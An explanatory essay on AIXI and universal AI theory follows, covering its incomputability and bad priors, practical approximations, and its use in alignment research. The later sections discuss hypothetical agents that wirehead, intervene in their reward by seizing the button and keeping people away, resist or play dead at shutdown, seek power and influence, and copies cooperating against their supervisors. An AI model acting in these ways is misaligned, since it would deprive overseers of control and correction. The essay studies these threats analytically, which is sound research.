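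A weaker standard for the general case compares an agent with the best that anyone could do from its present situation onward, so past mistakes don't count. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even this standard in some computable environments, because it stops exploring when the expected loss of reward from exploring exceeds the expected gain. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds extra exploration, and its average shortfall shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous. An agent trapped in "hell", where no action can improve its reward, also meets the standard perfectly.

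Kim and Lee recently proved a similar result for AIQI, an agent that resembles Q-learning more than AIXI. AIQI predicts the return that would follow each action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally acts at random. Given a suitable prior, it comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value. Every earlier agent with an optimality result this general planned with a model.

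### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's formula adds up the weights of infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without producing the next percept, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A computer can keep finding programs that belong in the sum, but it can't calculate how much weight is still missing.

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable for a related reason. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. This second program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

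Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove directly that AIXI is incomputable, whichever universal machine sets the program lengths. If a program could calculate AIXI's actions, another program could use it to create a hostile environment. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. Because the environment is computable, it has some weight in AIXI's prior, say one millionth. In this environment, AIXI keeps receiving 0 and learns to expect almost no reward from its own policy. Once it expects an average reward below one millionth, doing something else looks better, because the hostile environment alone raises the expected average reward of doing so to at least one millionth. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

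Some incomputable quantities can still be usefully approximated. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its answer and approach the right one, even if nobody can tell how close it is. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* had described AIXI as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved three years later that the standard version is not.

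They found two obstacles. First, AIXI may have to decide whether two actions are exactly equal in value. A computer can confirm that the values differ by calculating enough decimal places, but it can never confirm that they are equal, because a difference might appear further on. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and it loses little because the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

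The second obstacle is that Hutter's definition of value for an endless future leaves out all rewards in worlds that end. Given a choice between a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever, an agent using this definition takes the 0.01. The recursive definition, like Bellman's, counts each reward as it arrives, so an agent using it makes the sensible choice and takes the 1. The recursive definition is also easier to compute.

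| Planning problem | Finding the best action | Finding one within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| A known finite MDP | Computable in a reasonable time | Computable in a reasonable time |
| A known computable environment, with histories as states | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with the recursive definition | Not computable, and at most one level beyond limit computable | Limit computable, but not computable for some universal machines |
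| AIXI with Hutter's definition and an endless future | Not limit computable for some universal machines | Not limit computable for some universal machines |

As the table shows, an agent that knows its environment can in principle compute a nearly optimal policy even when it plans over histories. The mixture over all programs makes AIXI incomputable.

### AIXItl

Hutter addressed AIXI's incomputability with AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a candidate policy that proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. Because a program could be chosen simply for overestimating its reward, AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a formal proof that they never do so. In each cycle, it follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. Hutter argued that AIXItl is more intelligent, by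 his measure, than any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes time on the order of t × 2^l. Suppose l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and t is 1,000 steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40 million years to choose one action, and each additional bit would double that time. AIXItl shows that an agent of this kind can be computable, but it is no more practical than AIXI.

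### Priors that lock the agent in

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and so does AIXI's prior. In 2003 Hutter thought AIXI depended only slightly on the choice of universal machine, and that the only significant arbitrary choice was how far ahead the agent should look.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. A program for one machine can run on another through a translator of fixed length, so switching machines raises the limit on prediction errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can eventually correct its prior from the data, but an agent may never take the action that would show it was wrong.

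Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy the designer chooses, such as always pulling lever A. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, the environment sends it to hell, where the reward is always 0. An agent that keeps pulling A gets the same percepts from this environment as from the ordinary mixture, so nothing it sees can reduce its belief that deviating leads to hell.

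For instance, the agent could give hell a weight of 99% and the ordinary mixture about 1%. If values are average rewards between 0 and 1, pulling B can be worth at most about 0.01, even if the agent believes that B would give a reward of 1 every time in the ordinary mixture. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from lever A, it will keep pulling A. If B would in fact give 1 every time, the agent will keep getting half the reward it could. It calculates perfectly throughout, and given its prior, it is right not to explore.

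The same method can make AIXI worse than a coin toss at predicting a sequence of bits. If the dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right, AIXI will follow it and earn 1/3 per bit, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. The threat of hell works only on an agent that takes future rewards into account, so AIXI would predict such sequences well if it looked just one step ahead.

A second bad prior makes every policy optimal for any AIXI with a fixed lifetime. It mixes up the agent's actions so that they all have the same expected value. This prior is unnatural because it requires a machine with no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime.

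The dogmatic prior is harder to rule out. Requiring that ordinary programs not become much longer on the machine that defines the prior would not exclude it, because the dogmatic prior in the example adds only about seven bits to them. Markus Müller tried to identify a natural universal machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but the kind of solution he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because an agent that scores very high when intelligence is defined with one machine can score nearly as low as possible with another.

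This is a problem for Bayesian agents in general. Bellman and Kalaba's decision-maker could also start out almost certain that repairing a machine would destroy the factory, and would then never repair one. In a small problem, though, an engineer can spot the mistake in the prior. Hutter offered AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, so that nobody would have to choose a prior by hand. But someone still has to choose the universal Turing machine that determines the prior, and the effects of that choice are much harder to inspect.

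### No small version to solve by hand

Bellman's theory has small cases that anyone can work out completely. The factory owner's problem, for example, takes only a few lines of algebra. People could use such cases to check the theory, teach it and find where it broke down before they tried anything larger.

AIXI has no such cases. The lever example doesn't count, because it replaced infinitely many programs with two known environments. Even with two levers and one step left, the full agent would have to weigh every program that agrees with its history. For any fixed lifetime, its best actions would fit in a finite table, but no general procedure can produce that table. A faster computer can solve a somewhat larger MDP, but no computer, however fast, could finish AIXI's calculation or compute how close it had come. To get anything practical out of AIXI, researchers have to replace the mixture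 with something smaller or prove results about an agent they can never run.

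## What has AIXI contributed so far to practical AI and to alignment?

Researchers have built small agents based on AIXI's design and have used AIXI itself to study how very capable agents might go wrong. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter credited the theory with "significant contributions to many theoretical, philosophical, and practical AI questions". The theoretical contributions are easy to find, but there are few practical ones. The most concrete is a program that plays a version of Pac-Man.

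### An agent small enough to run

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, described the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. They replaced AIXI's methods of prediction and planning with ones that were practical to compute.

Their agent uses prediction trees in place of all computable worlds. Each tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. One tree might use only the last bit, while another uses earlier bits too in some cases. The agent mixes all the trees up to a fixed depth and gives smaller ones more weight, much as the Solomonoff prior favours shorter programs. An efficient algorithm calculates this mixture exactly without listing the trees. Instead of searching every possible future, as AIXI does, the agent samples hundreds or thousands of futures from the mixture and concentrates on the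 promising ones.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two reports that agree gains about 6.7. A player who knew all this, and listened until one door had two more reports in its favor than the other, would earn about 1.08 points per step. The agent learned to earn 1.12 per step in a test of 5,000 steps, and the difference could be due to chance.

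| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward with full search | Average reward with one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
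| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With this much experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible score on all eight problems. The last column shows the scores of a cruder planner, which tried each action followed by random ones and compared the averages. It did about as well on most problems, so these mainly tested learning. The exception was the extended tiger problem, where the agent must listen while sitting and then stand before it can open a door.

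The ninth problem was a Pac-Man maze with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent saw only 16 bits of information at a time. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Joel Veness, David Silver and their colleagues didn't expect their agent, an approximation of AIXI, to cope with real images or sounds. It also couldn't look far enough ahead for AIXI's built-in exploration to work, so they added random actions, as people do with Q-learning. This removed one of the main differences between AIXI and ordinary reinforcement learning. Four years later DQN, which Silver also worked on, learned Atari games from pixels without a universal prior.

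### A scale for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gave a formula for their measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. It gives simpler environments more weight:

score(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

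Suppose there were only two environments, a maze with a weight of 2/3 and a card game with a weight of 1/3. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the maze and nothing at cards scores 0.6, while a generalist that earns 0.7 in both scores 0.7. On another universal machine, the maze might be so much easier to describe that the weights became 0.9 and 0.1. The specialist would then score 0.81, more than the generalist's 0.7. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weights.

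Legg and Veness (2011) warned in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning this incomputable score into a practical test was not straightforward. They still thought that research on general intelligence needed a precise definition to measure progress reliably.

Legg wrote that paper at DeepMind, which he had co-founded the year before. Hutter moved there in 2019, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. The theory may well have influenced what DeepMind's founders thought was possible, but that would not mean DeepMind adopted its methods.

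Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that uses AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. The report places human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuous scale. It defines human-level AI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues take the idea of a continuous scale from the Legg-Hutter score, but say they do not use the score literally.

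Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI's theory arguably isn't the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build a modern combustion engine. They do see a connection with language models. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, so one can view training on internet text as a limited form of Solomonoff's universal prediction. This might help explain why the training works, but developers arrived at the method without AIXI. The soft Bellman equation has a similar relation to DPO. Genewein and colleagues call their theoretical arguments for the present approach incomplete and inconclusive.

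### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI receives percepts and chooses actions, but its model of the world leaves out the computation that chooses them. Researchers call this separation the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. It matters for alignment because a real AI system runs on a computer that people can copy, modify or switch off, and that the system could damage. In a standard example, a robot designed like AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't expect this to affect its later choices.

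AIXI has a related problem with other agents. A Bayesian learner is guaranteed to learn the truth only if its prior gives the truth some weight, however small, a condition that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a *grain of truth* in 1993. AIXI's prior includes every computable world, but a world that contains another AIXI is not computable. If two AIXIs played against each other, each would give the truth no weight, and the theorems about learning would not apply to either.

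Less powerful agents have the same difficulty. Suppose each player considers every strategy that a computer can carry out in one second per move. Working out the best reply to a mixture of all those strategies takes far more than a second, so a player who does this is using a strategy the opponent has not considered.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solved the problem with a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device from 2015 that answers questions about what programs will do, even if those programs query the oracle themselves. This could easily lead to contradictions. For example, a program might query whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A reflective oracle can avoid the contradiction by answering randomly in such borderline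 cases. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

With this device, Wyeth and colleagues constructed a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to mixtures of strategies in the set. Agents that use this set can learn to predict one another. In a repeated game with known rules, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. If the agents don't know the rules, their play still approaches an equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*, where they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and act for a while as if it were true.

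These strategies are only limit computable, and a Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who betray each other are in equilibrium, although both would do better if they cooperated.

Meulemans and colleagues remove the Cartesian boundary more directly. Their agent considers whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so its actions become evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 4 − 3p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 2/3. The Solomonoff prior favors such expectations because a universe with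 two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

This is a richer theory of interacting AI systems, but it does not necessarily make them safer, because copies of a model could use the same reasoning to cooperate against the people supervising them.

### Planning by predicting oneself

Two other variants bring AIXI closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. AIXI assumes that it will act optimally at every later step, so it has to work out what those optimal actions would be. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own future behaviour and chooses the best action given that prediction. The factory owner did much the same in policy iteration when asking whether one repair followed by the old habits would be an improvement. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares the way Self-AIXI refines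 its estimates to TD learning. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under strong assumptions, and Kim and Lee later proved a similar result without those assumptions.

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, learns action values by universal induction. Suppose it calculates an action's return from the rewards of the next ten steps. At step 100 it can't yet calculate the return from step 95, because that depends on rewards up to step 104. It therefore adds a return to its history only at intervals, say every twenty steps, and keeps twenty versions of the history with different starting points. At every step, one of these versions is ready for a new prediction, which the agent makes with a weighted mixture of possible predictors.

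AIQI learns from the rewards it receives and, unlike Q-learning, does not bootstrap. Its guarantee also needs a grain of truth, because the returns AIQI must predict depend on its own behaviour. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to meet this condition, so AIQI in its general form is no easier to run than the strategies of Wyeth and colleagues.

### Wireheading and off switches

Alignment researchers have also used AIXI to work out what a very capable reward maximizer would do. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving such agents a *delusion box*, a device that lets them alter their own percepts. In the lever example, this could be a third lever that does nothing useful but sets the reward signal to 1. An agent that maximizes only the signal should pull this lever forever, because no other lever can produce a higher reward.

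Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, report Ring and Orseau's conclusion that several kinds of advanced agent would take control of their inputs in this way. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey similarly concluded that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism.

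Muehlhauser and Hibbard also describe possible solutions. Hibbard proposed an agent that judges outcomes by its model of the world instead of by a reward signal. If its goal were for a factory to produce goods, it would gain nothing by altering the production figures on a screen. Dewey proposed agents that learn what people value from evidence about their preferences. Someone would still have to define the right goal for Hibbard's agent or decide what counts as evidence for Dewey's, and both are hard.

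In 1973, Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem" in computer security. Muehlhauser and Hibbard hoped that AIXI could provide a similar early warning about AI. The warning applies to agents that maximize a reward signal, and trained models may or may not be agents of this kind.

A reward maximizer might also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied *safe interruptibility*, the problem of letting people interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Q-learning is already safely interruptible to some extent because it is off-policy, so its update target does not depend on any action that a supervisor forces the agent to take next.

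*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) discusses a related design in which the agent plans as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button, so it has no reason to protect the button. But the agent may learn that people expect the button to work and will scrap an agent that ignores it. It would then have a reason to play dead when someone presses the button, and to seek influence over people so that it doesn't lose reward this way.

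In 2020, Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent, which evaluates its plans using unfavourable models of the world and sometimes asks a mentor to act in its place. They proved that the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor, but did not establish how long this takes. They also limited the risk that it would cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, though this protection weakens in more complex environments.

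### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get stronger results from a simpler agent. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L, which it never receives. After a long series of good rewards, the agent expects more of them as long as it stays in familiar situations. It therefore sees little to gain from trying something new, and believes it would risk a reward of −L.

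Suppose a familiar plan has a value of 0.8, and a new plan has a value of 1 if it succeeds. If the worst possible value is 0, an agent should try the new plan unless the chance of disaster is above 20%. If disaster instead brings a permanent reward of −L, with L = 999, the value of the new plan is 1 − 1,000p, where p is the chance of disaster, and the agent should reject the plan if p is above 0.02%.

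The agent can't rule out disaster, because its prior includes every program. Some programs behave like the familiar world until a particular event happens for the first time, then give a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent sees before the event is evidence against them. Leike and Hutter built the same kind of threat into their dogmatic prior to show how an agent could become stuck, while Ebtekar and Cohen use it to keep the agent away from danger.

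A mentor, who can be a person or a trusted AI policy, takes over in two situations:

- **Low confidence.** The mentor acts whenever the agent's estimate of its future value is −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough, even if the agent otherwise expects perfect rewards.
- **Exploration.** The mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. At step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, the mentor acts for exploration about 19% of the time around the millionth step, and about 3% around the billionth.

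Ebtekar and Cohen's first theorem concerns *regret*, the value an agent loses by not following a better policy. At each step, they compare the agent's value with what the best mentor could achieve from that point, so past mistakes don't count. The same is true of the weaker standard of optimality that AIXI fails. The expected total of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows little faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 1% of T after a million steps and 0.1% after a billion. In the long run, the agent therefore matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time.

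The safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognize from the agent's history. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some fixed constant C, the agent never takes an action that triggers the event before a mentor has, as long as it is following its reward-maximizing policy. If something else causes the event first, the agent hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down.

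The proof adds up the weights of the programs that punish the agent forever once the event has happened. Together they hold at least about 2^(−K) of the total weight, up to a constant. If L is large enough, this share brings the agent's estimated value down to −1 or lower, so the agent won't choose an action that triggers the event.

Protection against complicated events requires an enormous L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L would have to be about 10³⁰ even if C were zero. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that low confidence will hand control to the mentor at most

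L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

times on average, where w is the weight of the true environment in the prior. With γ = 0.9 and an environment of 100 bits, this limit is about 10³³ steps. The agent might need the mentor much less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would ever do much by itself in a realistic lifetime. A program that could recognize a real catastrophe from camera images would probably need far more than 100 bits.

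Other limitations keep the agent from being used in practice. It is incomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. The mentors must never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. Once a mentor has triggered an event, the agent may eventually trigger it too. The agent also avoids good events that are new, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

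### Has it made any deployed system safer?

None of these papers describes a deployed AI system that became safer because of research on AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations for future work and say that experiments are needed to find out whether the trade-off between performance and safety is acceptable for real tasks. They are somewhat optimistic because there is evidence that neural networks, like the Solomonoff prior, favour simple explanations. Another group has trained neural networks to be pessimistic, though for a different purpose.

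Some practical methods resemble the work on AIXI. One trains a model to raise the lowest score it gets from several reward models, as Cohen and Hutter's agent prepares for unfavourable worlds. In another, from 2018, a person blocks an agent's catastrophic actions until a second AI system has learned to block them. Neither method needs a universal prior, so the resemblance doesn't show that AIXI contributed to them.

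AIXI may have had some influence through the people who worked on it. Jan Leike, who with Hutter proved many of the results about its limits, was at Anthropic when his paper with Wyeth appeared, and Legg and Hutter work at DeepMind. Their work on AIXI could affect how they think about the safety of deployed models, but its influence would be hard to separate from that of everything else they know. There would be better evidence if developers took a safeguard from a theorem about AIXI and tested the same system with and without it. Testing Golden Handcuffs this way would first require a version that a computer can run.

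## Did the picture of a reward-maximizing agent mislead alignment research?

Research on wireheading and off switches usually starts with an agent that maximizes reward. AIXI and optimal policies in an MDP do this by definition. Training shapes a neural network by updating its weights, and nothing guarantees that the resulting network pursues reward. Alignment researchers have often applied conclusions about optimal policies to trained networks anyway. Alexander Turner, who proved some of the best-known results about optimal policies, came to think this was a serious mistake.

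### What reward does in a training step

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a coin. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end. The robot's policy has two weights. One, d, makes it go right whatever it sees, and the other, c, makes it go towards the coin. Its score for going right is

2d + c if the coin is on the right, or 2d − c if the coin is on the left

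and it goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The 2 reflects an assumption that the network learns a fixed direction more easily than it learns to look for a coin.

Both weights start at zero, so the robot goes right half the time. On its first trip it goes right and finds the coin. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is 0.5. A policy gradient step of size 1 then adds 0.5 to d and 0.25 to c, which raises the probability of going right to 78%. If the robot had gone left and found nothing, the weights would have changed by the same amounts, because making "left" less likely makes "right" more likely.

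After more training, d might be 1.6 and c 0.8. The robot now goes right 98% of the time and collects nearly all the reward. If somebody moves the coin to the left, the robot still goes right 92% of the time.

An optimal policy for this reward would turn left. The robot could not learn this from the training levels, because going right and going to the coin always earned the same reward there. The reward only set the size and direction of each change to the policy. The policy does not take reward as an input or predict it. If the designer deleted the reward function after training, the robot would behave the same way.

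Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous example of a model that produces the right output for the wrong reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which had to open chests with keys. In levels with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

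Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The results show that a policy can earn almost perfect rewards without learning to pursue what the reward measured. These agents were small and their training levels were narrow, so we can't infer how often large models will fail in the same way.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Since 2008, several writers had argued for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal would give an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Critics replied that these writers were attributing human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the dispute with mathematics, using optimal policies as their model of highly intelligent agents.

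A robot at a fork can take one path to permanent shutdown or another to a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the place where it ends up matters. Suppose the four possible endings have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the endings, and six of them give the 10 to shutdown. Staying on is optimal in the other 18. The proportion is the same for any four different rewards. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be optimal in one assignment in 1,001.

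Turner and his colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the optimal value from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down gets 1/2 on average. A robot in the hall can choose the best of three rooms, which gives it 3/4 on average. A robot that goes to the hall rather than shutting down therefore "seeks power" in this sense.

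The general proof relies on symmetry. If one action leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of everything the other action leads to, then swapping the rewards of matching outcomes turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. For most reward functions on the game's states, the policy with the best average reward avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions are nothing like the real score.

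The theorems have several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state themselves:

- They cover finite MDPs in which the agent can observe the whole state.
- The results about larger sets of outcomes require an agent that cares about the long-run average. An agent with a discount factor of zero would only compare the rewards of the next states.
- "Most reward functions" means most ways of reassigning the rewards, with each counted equally. Designers don't choose rewards at random.
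- More power doesn't always make an action optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The action with more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

The theorems' biggest limitation is that they concern only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments but expected the main conclusions to generalize. They also warned that a real-world agent that maximized average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could.

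Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) requires only that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. One example is a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of the six settings even though it maximizes nothing. The result doesn't cover a rule that always chooses A, because changing the setting can't redirect it.

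This condition is more realistic, because developers do redirect training by changing the reward. But someone still has to show that a particular training process is retargetable in the relevant way. If a network never learns to reach distant rewards, moving those rewards will not change what it does.

Thorstad also argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, because agents have several goals. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that most agents that want some power do not want enough to disempower humanity, so the argument for catastrophe has to show more than that an agent would seek power.

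A true reward maximizer has no competing goals unless the reward includes them, so this objection has little force against the ideal agent. It matters for trained models, whose goals researchers don't know in advance.

### Agents that take over their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, developed the wireheading argument for agents that have to learn what their reward depends on. Suppose a supervisor presses a button whenever a robot has cleaned a room well, and the button sends a reward of 1. The robot could conclude that clean rooms produce reward or that button presses do, and both explanations fit everything it has seen.

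The robot can find out by pressing the button itself. Say it has 100 rounds left and earns 0.8 per round on average by cleaning, for a total of 80. If the button is what matters, it can press it every round and earn 100. If not, it earns nothing for one round and then goes back to cleaning, for a total of 79.2. Trying the button is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the button is what matters.

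In this example the button explanation is correct, because the supervisor's opinion reaches the robot only through the button. Cohen and his colleagues point out that no observation can refute the conclusion that the reward itself was the goal. An agent that drew this conclusion would have a reason to keep people away from the button, and could always use more resources to make its control a little more secure. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

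The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do and plan rationally, which includes seeing the value of experiments. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and it must lose little by testing the explanations. It must also have enough possible actions that some way of controlling the reward exists, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about actions fails for an AI with only a few permitted actions, but that internet access would give it many more.

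These assumptions are about an agent that predicts its future rewards and chooses actions to increase them, as AIXI does. The robot in the corridor doesn't choose actions this way, so the argument doesn't apply to it, however well it performs. Whether a large trained model is more like AIXI or the robot is an open question.

### Turner's objection

In 2022 Turner argued that a trained policy does not, in general, optimize reward. He was mainly thinking of policy gradient methods such as PPO. An update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. If a robot picked up litter because it recognized litter, without any thought about reward, the update strengthens litter recognition.

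Training selects for agents that get high reward, so one might expect it to eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean floors or reaching the end of a level. Evolution selected for reproduction, but most people's main goal isn't to have as many descendants as possible. He also argued that the convergence theorems are a poor guide because they assume that an agent tries every action infinitely often, including actions that would destroy it.

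*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for saying that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize reward. Turner knew of no case in which it had created a system that did so intentionally. He wrote that he had himself "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of this confusion.

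The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Turner still worried about people instructing AI systems to carry out large projects, misuse by governments and the concentration of power. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about long training on tasks that reward only final outcomes, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea and might well produce agents with broad goals. Such training has since become common.

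### Replies

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy answered that Bostrom had been describing systems that keep learning and maximize long-term consequences, and that people will want such systems because they are useful. Designers of reinforcement learning algorithms do intend them to maximize reward. Kosoy argued that if a design would be dangerous even when learning worked perfectly, it would be strange to rely on imperfect learning to make it safe. She compared this to hoping that errors in the equations will get a rocket to the moon.

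This is a good reason not to be reassured by Turner's argument, but it doesn't show what imperfect learning will produce. The CoinRun agents failed to learn the intended goal, but did not become reward maximizers either.

According to another reply in the same discussion, training on many different tasks could select for reward-seeking, even if training on one task does not. A very capable agent will score higher if it learns a general method for working out what each new task rewards. For example, working out how the work will be marked helps with collecting coins, writing sonnets and fixing software, whereas collecting coins doesn't help with the other two.

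Language models make this easier still, because they learn about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner later accepted that in 2022 he had overlooked this. A model's reasoning may already involve its grader when it produces a good answer, and the update can then strengthen that part of the reasoning too.

Other critics pointed to agents that plan. If AlphaZero searched for long enough, it would reach the end of every game and use the real results. Turner replied that most of its strength doesn't come from searching for the reward directly, since it normally has to stop before the end of the game and rely on its network's estimates. Both sides are right about part of the system, and the important question is how much information about reward the agent uses when it makes a decision.

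| Agent | What it uses to choose an action | How it can miss the reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Predictions of all its future rewards | Its predictions are wrong |
| AlphaZero | Search, the rules of the game and estimates of the result | The search stops early and the estimates are wrong |
| DQN | Learned estimates of the return from each action | The estimates are wrong in new situations |
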